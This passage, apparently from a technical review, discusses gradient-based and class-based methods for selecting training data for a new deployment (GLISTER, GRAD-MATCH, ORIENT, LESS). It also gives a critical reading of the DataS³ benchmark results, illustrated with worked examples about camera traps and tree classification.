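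$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \eta g_z,\, q) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, q) \;\approx\; -\eta\; g_q \cdot g_z$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on $z$ lowers the loss on $q$. Adding these products over the steps of a training run gives a first-order influence score. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces this score to a 2020 method for finding mislabelled training examples and uses it to choose training data.

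In logistic regression, the gradient of an example is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Suppose a query has $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 1$ and $p = 0.5$. Its gradient is $(-0.5, -1)$. A pool example with the same $x$ and the same label has the same gradient, so the dot product of the two gradients is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. If the pool example has the opposite label, its gradient is $(0.5, 1)$ and the dot product is $-1.25$. Any method that compares only inputs must rank these two pool examples equally, because their embeddings are identical. But one gradient step of size 0.1 on the first lowers the query loss from 0.693 to 0.576 (the first-order approximation gives 0.568), while the same step on the second raises it to 0.826.

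Something similar holds for large networks if we look only at the last layer, as most methods for images do. Let $h$ be the embedding that enters the last layer, and let $e$ be the error, the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023), in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, show that the product of two last-layer gradients is

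$$g_q \cdot g_z = (e_q \cdot e_z)\,(h_q \cdot h_z + 1)$$

The second factor is the similarity of the embeddings, plus one for the layer's constant term. The labels affect only the first factor, the agreement of the errors. Suppose the model assigns a picture of a park fox probabilities of 0.5 for fox, 0.4 for jackal and 0.1 for deer. Its error is $(-0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. The product of this error with that of a pool fox given the same prediction is $+0.42$, or $-0.48$ if the pool picture is labelled "jackal". For a pool fox that the model already recognises with 98% confidence, the product is about 0.015, because the model has little left to learn from it.

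The last-layer product thus accounts for wrong labels and for images that would teach the model nothing, which plain similarity misses. It does not help when the embedding mostly encodes the background, since pool foxes in front of similar forest would still score highest.

### Searching for the subset with the lowest query loss

With labels, the ecologist can also try to choose a training subset to minimise the average loss on the query set directly. This is a bilevel problem, because the outer search over subsets needs a separate inner training run for each subset it considers. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues proposed a series of shortcuts in *GLISTER* (2021).

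Their first shortcut replaces the inner training run with a single gradient step on the candidate subset. They also compute gradients only for the last layer, and use the first-order approximation above to estimate what each further example would add. The method then builds the subset greedily, recomputing the query gradient as it goes. In the logistic example, with a step size of 0.1, choosing one correctly labelled copy of the query raises the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.56 and lowers the score of a second copy from 1.25 to 1.09. Queries that the chosen examples have already helped have less influence on later choices, which favours examples that help the other queries. The method repeats the selection with the current model every 20 passes over the training subset.

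For small networks they reduce computation further by recomputing the query gradient only occasionally and taking a block of top-scoring examples each time. If the gradient is computed just once, this is a plain ranking by influence score, which does nothing to avoid selecting duplicates.

Killamsetty and colleagues tested GLISTER on deliberately damaged training sets, using a clean validation set as the query set. In one test they removed 90% of the images from 30% of the classes. On CIFAR-10, with subsets of 30% and 50% of the data, a version of GLISTER did around 7% better than the other methods. One of those methods used a random subset with classes balanced like the validation set's, so class information alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain may have come from reselecting the subset every 20 passes, which can show the model more distinct images than a subset drawn once. In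 a second test they gave wrong labels to 30% of a small set of DNA sequences, and GLISTER beat training on the whole set.

That second result fits the theory, in which dropping noisy examples can help even without any shift. The validation sets were also large. Where a dataset came without one, they set aside 10% of its training data, whereas the ecologist's 300 labelled images are less than 0.2% of her pool. Because a method can overfit a small validation set, they also offered versions that combine the score with either a measure of how well the subset covers the training data or random selection. The version with random selection did so well on CIFAR-10.

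### Matching the query gradient

Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GRAD-MATCH*, choose examples and weights together, so that the weighted sum of the chosen gradients comes as close as possible to a target gradient:

$$\min_{S,\, w}\; \Big\| \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, g_i - g_Q \Big\| + \lambda \|w\|^2, \qquad |S| \le B$$

For targeted selection, the target $g_Q$ is the gradient on the query set, and the $\lambda$ term discourages putting most of the weight on a few examples. The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly adds the example whose gradient is most aligned with the part of the target that the current subset doesn't reproduce, then refits all the weights.

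Suppose the gradients of images $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the fox and heron example have the same coordinates as their embeddings: $(0.9, 0.1)$, $(0.88, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.6)$. The target is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Image $a$ has the largest product with the target, so it is selected first, with a weight of 0.61. This leaves a remainder of about $(-0.05, 0.44)$. Image $b$ has almost no product with this remainder, while $c$ has a product of 0.25, so $c$ is selected next. With weights of about 0.38 on $a$ and 0.77 on $c$, the sum equals the target. A ranking by influence score would have selected $a$ and $b$.

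For convex losses, Killamsetty and colleagues prove that after $T$ training steps the best model so far satisfies

$$\min_t \mathcal{L}_Q(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_Q(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{D\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{D}{T}\sum_{t} \mathrm{Err}_t$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_t$ is the mismatch between the subset's gradient and the query gradient at step $t$, $\sigma$ limits the size of the gradients and $D$ the size of the parameters. If the mismatch is zero throughout, the loss on the query set goes to its minimum.

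But if a subset reproduced the query gradient at every step, training on it would update the model exactly as training on the query set does, and the model would overfit the same 300 images. The pool can add something only when the match is imperfect, or when the method selects so rarely that the model trains for a while on images outside the query set. The query-only baseline is therefore especially important for gradient matching, because training on the query set matches its gradient exactly without any selection.

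Most of the experiments in *GRAD-MATCH* aimed to speed up training by matching the gradient of the full training set. With 30% of the data, training was typically about three times faster and accuracy around one percentage point lower. Only the tests with scarce classes used the validation gradient. In those, the method beat training on the whole imbalanced set on MNIST, and also on CIFAR-10 as the proportion of scarce classes rose. Full training was a weak baseline, since it kept the wrong class frequencies and its outputs weren't corrected for them.

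Balles and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. They trained on only part of each batch to save computation, using gradient matching to pick the part whose weighted gradient best reproduced that of the whole batch. They compared this with training on a random part of the same size, across five combinations of model and dataset, four with images and one with film reviews. On the three datasets where they measured gradient accuracy, the matched parts had more accurate gradients than the random ones. But the models trained on matched parts were not consistently better, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.

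This result doesn't carry over directly to the park. A random part of a batch already gives the right gradient on average, so matching could only reduce noise. When the pool is mismatched, a random subset's gradient is biased, and matching could also correct this bias. The result does show that a smaller gradient error doesn't guarantee a better model, and that every such comparison should include a random baseline. Balles and colleagues added one because earlier work on this kind of training had left it out.

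### Tests with a real shift

*ORIENT* (Karanam, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2022) applies submodular mutual information to labelled data from a different source. It measures similarity by the cosine between last-layer gradients, and uses the mutual information measures described earlier, including the facility-location one, to pick source images that resemble the labelled target images and together cover all of them. It also proves that GLISTER (for certain losses), GRAD-MATCH and a related method, CRAIG, are versions of this framework when the matching target is a held-out set from the deployment. GRAD-MATCH, for example, amounts to adding up similarities to the queries and rewarding diversity.

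The experiments used two collections of images of everyday objects. Office-31 has 31 categories and three domains: Amazon product pictures, digital SLR photographs and webcam images. Office-Home has 65 categories and four domains, including clip art and real photographs. Each test used one domain as the source and another as the target. The labelled target set contained two images per category in Office-31 and about a fifth of the target domain in Office-Home. ORIENT kept 30% of the source data and reselected it every 20 epochs. The baselines trained on either the full source data or a random 30% of it, plus the target images in both cases. The table shows accuracy averaged over all pairs of domains for two loss functions, CCSA and d-SNE, which pull together images of the same category from both domains.

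| Dataset and loss function | Full source + target | Random 30% + target | ORIENT, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, CCSA | 75.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| Office-31, d-SNE | 74.0% | 71.7% | 74.5% |
| Office-Home, CCSA | 57.4% | 55.1% | 60.5% |
| Office-Home, d-SNE | 57.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |

ORIENT beat the random subset by about three to five points in every row at the same budget, so the choice of images mattered. It roughly matched the full source in three of the four rows, in about a third of the time. In the remaining row it clearly beat the full source, by three points on average and in 11 of the 12 pairs of domains. When the two domains were very close, as with the SLR camera and the webcam, the full source did slightly better, as expected from the fox weights.

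Karanam and colleagues did not include a model trained on the target images alone. That baseline might have been strong on Office-Home, where a fifth of the target domain was labelled. The test also favoured selection because every category had labelled examples in the target set, whereas a rare species in a park may have none.

*Exploration into gradient-based coreset methods for targeted subset selection* (Zhu, Hulkund and Beery, 2026) applies gradient matching to deployments with uneven classes. Its method, Grad-Match-ACF, sets the budget for each class according to how often the class occurs in the deployment. If the park is 60% zebras, about 60% of the budget goes to zebras, and gradient matching would decide which ones. GRAD-MATCH already solves a separate problem for each class to save memory, so class budgets are easy to add.

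Zhu and colleagues report that the method performed best on most deployments in the benchmark by Hulkund and colleagues. It was also up to 18 times faster than the leading gradient-matching methods on deployments with long tails, where a few classes supply most of the images. They still find gradient-matching methods hard to scale to large pools. The traditional coreset methods they name as competitors aim to match the pool's distribution rather than the deployment's. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from class frequencies alone, and the simple sampling rule at the start of this section's example could achieve that part without gradients.

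### How LESS scores a language-model pool

Language models have much larger gradients. A model with seven billion parameters has a gradient of seven billion numbers for each example, and *LESS* scores about 270,000 instructions with their answers. Xia and colleagues want to improve one ability, such as reasoning, using only a few labelled examples of it. They have 285 for a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and nine, one per language, for a multilingual reading task.

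An influence score depends on the model's parameters during training, and those depend on which data the method selects. Xia and colleagues get around this circular dependence with a short warm-up, in which they train on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save the model after each. They report that skipping the warm-up makes the selection worse.

Xia and colleagues use LoRA for the warm-up and then compute gradients only for LoRA's small added matrices. These matrices are less than 2% of the model's size, but each example's gradient still has up to 140 million numbers. A random projection reduces these to 8,192. Each new number is the sum of all the old ones with randomly chosen plus and minus signs, which approximately preserves the inner products between vectors. With 8,192 numbers, the random error in a cosine similarity is about 0.01. The projected gradients for the whole pool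 at four checkpoints take up roughly 35 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and they can be reused for any new target task.

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. LESS therefore represents a pool example by the step that Adam would take on it, and a query by its plain gradient. The score of pool example $z$ for a group of queries $Q_j$ is

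$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, Q_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar{\eta}_i\, \cos\!\left(\bar{g}_{Q_j}(\theta_i),\; \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model after warm-up epoch $i$, $\bar{\eta}_i$ the average learning rate in that epoch, $\bar{g}_{Q_j}$ the group's average gradient and $\Gamma$ the Adam step, both after projection. Each exam subject or language is one group. A pool example's final score is its highest score for any group, and LESS keeps the top 5%, which Xia and colleagues found was often enough to beat the full pool. The model that does the scoring can be smaller than the one that they finally train.

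They use the cosine because long answers, whose gradient is an average over many words, tend to have small gradients. The plain product therefore favoured short answers and led to markedly worse models. But the size of a gradient also reflects how wrong the model is, and the cosine removes that information along with the effect of answer length. In the logistic example, if the model already gave the right answer with probability 0.99, the product for a correctly labelled copy would drop from 1.25 to 0.0005, while the cosine would stay at 1. The product may be better for an ecologist whose images each have one label, since answer length doesn't vary.

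Taking the maximum over groups also lets one subject with many close matches fill most of the budget. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) builds on the LESS pipeline and aims for a better balance. Nayak and colleagues keep a separate score for every pair of query and pool example so they can use the scores in other selection rules.

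Ranking by influence has the same problem with duplicates as ranking by similarity. Deng, Li and Li (2024) show an extreme case in *Influential Language Data Selection via Gradient Trajectory Pursuit*. They selected from 10,000 records of an agent solving household tasks in a text game, and trained a small language model to predict the agent's next action. With 2,000 records, a LESS-style ranking reached 43.2% accuracy, against 80.5% for random selection. The three highest-ranked records all involved putting a remote control in an armchair in the same room. The comparison puts LESS at a disadvantage, because the game has no subtasks over which to take the maximum, and because the target had the same mixture of tasks as the pool, which is the case where random selection does best.

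Their own method solves for the weights of many examples jointly, as GRAD-MATCH does, and reached 82.1%. With 500 records it scored 52.7%, compared with 42.7% for random choice and 38.9% for the ranking. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one example at a time and refits the weights after each, so it becomes slow at large budgets. Deng and colleagues start from twice as many candidates as they need, fit all the weights at once, keep the half with the largest weights, and repeat about five times. This is up to 17 times faster.

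Two other approaches avoid gradients. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) records each example's loss at several checkpoints and keeps those whose losses rise and fall with the loss on a held-out validation set. It matched or beat methods that use more compute on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though those experiments tested shrinking a dataset rather than moving to a new deployment. Datamodels estimate an example's effect by training many models on different subsets, which takes far more compute.

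### Guessing the labels of unlabelled queries

An ecologist without an expert to label the queries could have a model label them and treat its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true. The version of GLISTER for active learning uses pseudo-labels for unlabelled pool images, and Kothawade and colleagues do the same when they adapt GLISTER to targeted selection. Using pseudo-labels for the queries is riskier because the whole selection depends on them.

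Suppose the model gives a park animal a 60% chance of being a fox, so the pseudo-label is "fox". In the logistic setting, with $x = (1, 2)$ again, the query's gradient is $-0.4x$, and a pool fox with the same embedding gets a product of $+0.8$. If the animal is really a jackal, the true gradient is $+0.6x$ and the true product is $-1.2$. The method would then pick the images that increase the model's confidence in its mistake. Using the probabilities themselves as labels doesn't help, because the prediction then equals the label and the gradient is zero.

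A confidence threshold would remove this query, but it would leave mostly pictures that the model already handles well, which are of little use for finding what it still needs to learn. It would also keep queries that the model gets wrong with high confidence. These do limited harm with plain dot products, because a pseudo-label that agrees with a confident prediction produces a tiny gradient. With cosine similarity, however, each one counts as much as any other query unless the method averages the queries first.

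BioCLIP 2's accuracy varies by location. Its pseudo-labels might be good enough at cameras where it already does well, but they would mislead the ecologist most at cameras where it does badly, which is where she most needs better training data.

Pseudo-labels are safer for counting than for choosing individual images. If a classifier's error rates are the same in the park as in the pool, the matrix method can correct the estimated share of foxes across 3,000 pictures without identifying which ones show foxes, whereas a gradient method needs the correct label for each picture.

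## The DataS³ benchmark: twenty real deployments in vision

Hulkund and colleagues built DataS³ from five image collections whose sites really differ, choosing four settings in each as deployments. They measured how well a model did in each setting after training on different subsets of the pool. Most of the tests with labelled query sets instead degraded a clean dataset on purpose, for example by making some classes scarce.

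### The deployments

Three of the datasets are classification tasks. iWildCam, the camera-trap collection, covers 182 species, and each deployment is a cluster of cameras. Auto Arborist has street-level photographs of over a million trees in 23 American and Canadian cities, and the task is to classify each tree by genus. Its deployments are Surrey, Calgary, Los Angeles and Washington DC. GeoDE has 61,490 crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of everyday object from six world regions. Two of its deployments are countries, Nigeria and Indonesia, and the other two are small groups of object classes.

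In NuScenes the model predicts the steering angle from an image taken from a moving car. The deployments are one district of Boston and three of Singapore, and the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. In FishDetection the model draws a box around every fish in an underwater video frame. The deployments are lakes in the Pacific Northwest, the Pacific Ocean, the East Atlantic and the Gulf of Mexico. The score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough.

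It matters to the ecologist whether the pool already has images from her own park. In 16 of the 20 deployments, the pool includes the deployment's own site or region. The exceptions are iWildCam 2 and 4, whose cameras are not in the pool, and Los Angeles and Washington. Hulkund and colleagues place those two cities outside the pool in their main text, but their appendix places them in it and Surrey and Calgary outside. The main text is almost certainly right, because the expert subset for Los Angeles consists of images from San Francisco and San Jose.

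The region labels for the iWildCam deployments are also doubtful. Hulkund and colleagues call the regions Central America, Eastern Africa, Southern Africa and Southeast Asia, but they list chimpanzees for Central America and African elephants, impala and lions for Southeast Asia. Judging by the species lists, deployments 1 and 2, which share nine species, are in African forest, and deployments 3 and 4 are in African savannah.

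The query sets have between 301 and about 6,000 examples. Hulkund and colleagues drew them from the deployment data so that each class appears at least twice. The ecologist can't do this, because she would need to know the species in her images before choosing the query set. The benchmark therefore avoids one of her main worries, that a small sample will miss a rare species. This sampling also helps the unlabelled methods, since it gives them images of rare species to match.

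Hulkund and colleagues built each expert subset from metadata. For iWildCam they kept images from the deployment's own or nearby cameras and dropped species that don't occur in the deployment. For Auto Arborist's Washington deployment they used images from Charlottesville, Pittsburgh and New York. For NuScenes and FishDetection they used images from the same district or waters. For the two GeoDE deployments defined by objects, they used images of those objects. The subsets average 4% of the pool for GeoDE, 8% for Auto Arborist, 10% for NuScenes, 11% for iWildCam and 20% for FishDetection.

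Every subset then goes through the same training recipe. The main results come from fully fine-tuning ResNet50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, or, for the fish data, YOLOv8n, a small object detector.

### Results by the information each method had

The table compares the whole pool with the expert subset, the better of two methods that use only unlabelled query images (a similarity threshold and clustering), and the better of two class rules (dropping absent classes and matching class frequencies). The class rules don't apply to steering angles or fish boxes.

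| Deployment | Own site in pool? | Whole pool | Expert subset | Better unlabelled method | Better class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE 1 | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GeoDE 2 | yes | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GeoDE 3 | yes | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GeoDE 4 | yes | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| iWildCam 1 | yes | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| iWildCam 2 | no | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
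| iWildCam 3 | yes | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| iWildCam 4 | no | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Surrey | yes | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Calgary | yes | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | no | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Washington DC | no | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Boston Seaport (error) | yes | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.040 | – |
| Holland Village (error) | yes | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.042 | – |
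| One-North (error) | yes | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.049 | – |
| Queenstown (error) | yes | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.086 | – |
| Fish, Pacific Northwest | yes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 | – |
| Fish, Pacific | yes | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | – |
| Fish, East Atlantic | yes | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | – |
| Fish, Gulf of Mexico | yes | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | – |

Training on the expert subsets beat training on the whole pool in 18 of the 20 deployments. The better unlabelled method beat the whole pool in 7 of the 20, and the better class rule beat it in 11 of the 12 classification deployments.

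Some of these wins are too small to be meaningful. In GeoDE 1 and 2, the deployment includes all 40 object classes, so dropping absent classes removes nothing and the model is trained again on the whole pool of 53,000 images. Its accuracy was still one point below the all-data model in one country and one point above it in the other. Four of the 18 expert wins and two of the 11 class-rule wins are also one-point differences. The expert gains on GeoDE are not much larger, at two to three points. For GeoDE 3 and 4, the expert subset is probably the same as the subset left after dropping absent classes, because both have 1,400 images in GeoDE 3 and 2,600 in GeoDE 4. Their accuracies still differ by two points in GeoDE 3 and one point in GeoDE 4.

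Class rules beat the expert subsets in three of the four iWildCam deployments and in GeoDE 3. The expert subsets' performance is therefore only a lower bound on what selection could achieve, although Hulkund and colleagues call them "oracle" subsets.

### What the unlabelled methods gained

Comparing against a random subset of equal size would show whether the unlabelled methods' seven wins come from using the query images. Hulkund and colleagues left that baseline out of their main results and plotted it only for linear probes, because training so many full models would have taken too much compute.

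Another of their methods, CLIP-score filtering, can serve as a partial substitute. It keeps the pool images that best match a written caption, as scored by CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. A caption might name the species, the time and the country. Hulkund and colleagues group it with the methods that have a labelled query set, but by their description it compares each pool image with its own caption and doesn't use the query set. It also kept the same number of images in every deployment of a dataset, for example 97,000 of the 130,000 in iWildCam. It therefore filters for quality rather than selecting data for a particular deployment.

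This filter beat the whole pool in five of the 16 deployments where Hulkund and colleagues tried it. It also came within a point of the better unlabelled method in four of that method's seven wins. In iWildCam 2, the largest of them, clustering reached 0.47 and the caption filter 0.46, against 0.34 for the whole pool. In Surrey the figures were 0.39 and 0.38. So the gain in these deployments probably doesn't come from resemblance to the query images. Dropping part of the pool may have helped for some other reason, such as a different balance of classes. The unlabelled methods clearly beat the filter in their two NuScenes wins, with an error of 0.040 against 0.073 in Boston and 0.049 against 0.071 in One-North. Hulkund and colleagues did not run the filter on the fish.

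Some of the losses are hard to explain by the choice of data. In Calgary, clustering kept 703,000 of the 781,000 images, and accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.14. The pool has about 123,000 Calgary images, so about 45,000 would have remained even if every discarded image had come from Calgary. The method should have discarded few Calgary images, because it keeps the clusters closest to Calgary's query images. In Queenstown, dropping a tenth of the pool multiplied the error by eight.

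The Calgary figure may mean that the models mostly predicted one common genus. The threshold, the clustering and the caption filter all scored between 0.11 and 0.14 there, with three different ways of training, as happens when a model gives the same answer for nearly every tree. Hulkund and colleagues warn that long-tailed data pushes classifiers towards the predominant classes. If that happened in Calgary, these methods failed because training on their subsets went wrong, and their scores are little evidence of whether the subsets resembled the city.

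### Where the gains are large

The largest gain was in Surrey, where accuracy rose from 0.35 with training on the whole pool to 0.86 with training on an expert subset containing 9% of the images. On the project's website, Hulkund and colleagues advertise "accuracy gains up to 51.3 percent". That figure is in percentage points, and in relative terms accuracy more than doubled.

Most of that gain didn't require knowing which images came from Surrey. Auto Arborist covers about 300 genera, and Surrey has 66 of them. Dropping the other genera raised accuracy to 0.67, and matching Surrey's genus frequencies raised it to 0.74. That is 39 of the 51 points, which suggests that the main problem with the whole pool was its mix of genera.

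Hulkund and colleagues did not compare the class-matched subsets with correcting the outputs of the model trained on the whole pool, a remedy for label shift that takes less compute. They did not make this comparison for GeoDE 3 and 4 either. Only two object classes occur in GeoDE 3 and three in GeoDE 4, while the model trained on the whole pool could predict any of 40.

In Los Angeles and Washington, where the pool has no images of the city, matching class frequencies gave an accuracy of only 0.23. The expert subsets of neighbouring cities reached 0.38 and 0.39, up from 0.16 and 0.14. So location was informative beyond the class counts, perhaps because trees, streets and weather look more alike in nearby cities. But accuracy was still less than half of Surrey's, and a person chose these subsets by location, without a selection method.

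The camera traps show the opposite pattern. Choosing by location changed accuracy by between −1 and +3 points, while matching class frequencies gained 8, 15, 3 and 8 points in the four deployments. iWildCam 2 and 4 are most like the ecologist's new park because the pool has no images from their cameras. In both, choosing nearby cameras gained one point, while matching class frequencies gained 15 and 8. The unlabelled methods gained 13 points in iWildCam 2 and lost 6 in iWildCam 4. These results rest on few sites. iWildCam 2 has only nine cameras, so one unusual camera can change its result by several points.

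Hulkund and colleagues report gains of up to 11.9% from expert subsets on iWildCam, but the largest gain in their results is three points. They also say that deployments 1, 3 and 4 gained more than deployment 2 because the pool has many Thomson's gazelles and only deployment 2 has that species. But their species lists don't include the gazelle for any deployment, and deployment 1 lost a point while deployments 2 and 4 each gained one. The general idea that a mismatch in classes makes the whole pool a poor training set fits the results of the class rules much better than those of the expert subsets.

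NuScenes has no classes to match, and the pool supposedly contains only the four districts. Whether local data alone was enough seems to have depended on how much there was.

| District | Images in expert subset | Change in error compared with the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Seaport | 20,000 | −42% |
| One-North | 10,000 | −44% |
| Queenstown | 7,000 | −19% |
| Holland Village | 4,600 | +133% |

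With the fox weights, too, outside data helped when the matching sample was small and hurt when it was large. Holland Village may also gain more from the rest of the pool because two of the other districts are in the same city. But four points are weak evidence of a pattern. The expert subsets also total 42,000 images while the pool has 100,000, which doesn't fit the statement that the pool contains only these districts.

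In Holland Village, no subset beat the whole pool. The best one, from the caption filter, had an error of 0.032, against 0.021 for the whole pool. Hulkund and colleagues incorrectly say that other subsets beat the whole pool there even though the expert subset does not. Their statement that a better subset exists for every deployment is also slightly too strong, since one was found in 19 of the 20.

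The smallest successful subset relative to its pool was for fish detection in the East Atlantic, where a detector trained on 6,000 images scored 0.39 and one trained on all 841,000 scored 0.32. Each detector trained for 100 passes over its data, so the second trained on the East Atlantic images just as often, along with 835,000 others. Class frequencies can't explain the gap, because the task has only one class. A small detector may lack the capacity to do well in all waters at once, a limit discussed under theory. In the Pacific Northwest lakes and the Gulf of Mexico, the expert subsets were much larger and the gain was one point.

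### How the gains depend on training

Hulkund and colleagues repeated the experiments, except those on fish, with a vision transformer (ViT), a different kind of image network, trained in two lighter ways. With LoRA, expert subsets beat the whole pool in 13 of 16 deployments, compared with 14 of the same 16 with full fine-tuning. The gains on Auto Arborist were again large, between 21 and 46 points. The better unlabelled method beat the whole pool in 6 of 16 deployments in both cases.

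The ViT with LoRA replicates the results of the fully fine-tuned ResNet50 suspiciously closely. Across the five selection methods on iWildCam and Auto Arborist, the two networks are within a point of each other in 30 of 40 accuracy comparisons, although their architectures and pretraining differ. Both sets of results also include the collapse in Calgary to 0.14 and the eightfold error in Queenstown. Perhaps the subsets determine the outcome almost completely, but some entries may also have been carried over from one set of results to the other. GeoDE 3 supports the suspicion of carried-over entries, since with LoRA the expert subset scored 0.994 and the apparently identical class-rule subset scored 0.83, the same as with ResNet50.

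With linear probes, the expert subsets gave smaller gains. On Auto Arborist they gained 17, 11, 5 and 20 points, against 51, 38, 22 and 25 with full fine-tuning. On iWildCam the linear probes lost between 6 and 16 points in every deployment.

The other probe results can't be used for this comparison. The GeoDE expert subsets score between 0.08 and 0.12, while the class rule scores 0.92 and 0.90 on apparently the same images. To score that low on GeoDE 3, a model that can predict only its two classes would have to be wrong about nine times out of ten. The NuScenes whole-pool errors of 0.508, 0.420, 0.606 and 0.688 match the iWildCam whole-pool accuracies to within 0.001, so someone probably pasted them into the wrong rows. The expert subsets won four of the remaining eight deployments.

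The Auto Arborist results seem to contradict the theory of misspecified models, which suggests that a probe should gain more from a targeted subset than a network that can change all its parameters. Hulkund and colleagues think the choice of data matters less for a probe because its embeddings stay the same whatever it trains on. That may well explain part of the result. A fully trained network can use 70,000 Surrey images to learn features that tell Surrey's trees apart, while a probe can only reweight features it already has. But the choice of data can matter for a probe, since on iWildCam one trained on only about 300 query images beat one trained on the whole pool by 17 to 35 points. The expert subsets may simply have been poor choices for the probe.

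So an ecologist shouldn't assume that a quick linear probe will rank subsets the same way full fine-tuning does. On iWildCam 1, dropping the absent species lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.35 but raised the fully fine-tuned network's from 0.66 to 0.74.

### Conditions that favour selection

The class rules had better information than a query set would give. Hulkund and colleagues describe the frequencies as those of the deployment itself, which a park biologist might know, and the classes to drop as those missing from the test data. They don't say that they estimated either from the query set, which would have given distorted frequencies. In iWildCam 4, which has 33 classes and a query set of 309 images, a species that makes up one image in a thousand would appear at least twice, so it would look more than six times as common as it is. The 11 wins out of 12 therefore show how well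 the rules work with accurate class frequencies, and an ecologist who estimates the frequencies from 300 labelled images should expect somewhat worse results. Zhu and colleagues also set their class budgets by the deployment's frequencies, so their good results on this benchmark may depend on the same advantage.

Some of the frequency-matched subsets probably contain repeated images. In iWildCam 1, the pool has only 8,100 images of the deployment's species, but the frequency-matched set has 117,000. Either each image appears about 14 times on average or the sampler added species that the deployment lacks. Repetition seems likelier, given how well the set did. It would be a form of weighting, and would also give the model many more training steps on the relevant images. In GeoDE 3, the 1,400 images left after dropping absent classes scored 0.83, while a frequency-matched set of 48,000 scored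 0.88. If the larger set contains only the right classes, it must repeat the same 1,400 images. Hulkund and colleagues don't give the number of training passes for the classification models, so we can't tell how much of any gain comes from training longer.

Hulkund and colleagues also made several attempts with each selection method, such as four subset sizes for frequency matching, and report the best-performing subset for each deployment. The only validation data they mention is a tenth of the training subset, which they used to choose the learning rate and batch size, so they must have picked the best subset by its score in the deployment. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of four runs will score about one point above the average. That difference is negligible in Surrey, but it is a third or more of every expert-sized gain on GeoDE.

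The way they tuned the learning rate may also have put the model trained on the whole pool at a disadvantage. The tenth of the Surrey subset used for tuning consists of Surrey trees, so the settings that do best on it should suit Surrey, whereas the tenth of the whole pool consists mostly of trees from other cities. If they had tuned every model on a labelled query set from the deployment, the gap might have been smaller.

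NuScenes and most of FishDetection consist of video frames, and Hulkund and colleagues split NuScenes and at least some of the fish data at random. Neighbouring frames of one drive can then land in both the pool and the test set. A model trained only on the local images has fewer other images to fit and can more easily memorise these near-copies, which would make local data look more valuable than it is in those eight deployments. In iWildCam, where the researchers avoided this problem by keeping each burst of photographs in a single split, choosing training images by location gained almost nothing.

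## Training on the query set itself, and local adaptation in the field

If an expert has labelled the 300 park images, the ecologist could skip selection and train only on those. Hulkund and colleagues included this query-only baseline in DataS³. With full fine-tuning, it beat training on the whole pool in 3 of the 20 deployments, tied in one and lost in 16. The table gives accuracy for the 12 classification deployments, with both full fine-tuning and linear probes. "Best subset" is the highest-scoring subset of any kind, including the expert subsets.

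| Deployment | Query images | Query only, full fine-tuning | Whole pool, full fine-tuning | Best subset, full fine-tuning | Query only, probe | Whole pool, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE 1 | 500 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GeoDE 2 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GeoDE 3 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GeoDE 4 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
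| iWildCam 1 | 301 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| iWildCam 2 | 302 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| iWildCam 3 | 301 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| iWildCam 4 | 309 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Surrey | 1,500 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Calgary | 1,500 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Los Angeles | 1,500 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Washington DC | 1,500 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

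The query-only models also did worse in all eight driving and fish deployments, sometimes by a wide margin. In the Gulf of Mexico, a model trained on 500 query frames scored 0.079, compared with 0.59 for one trained on the whole pool.

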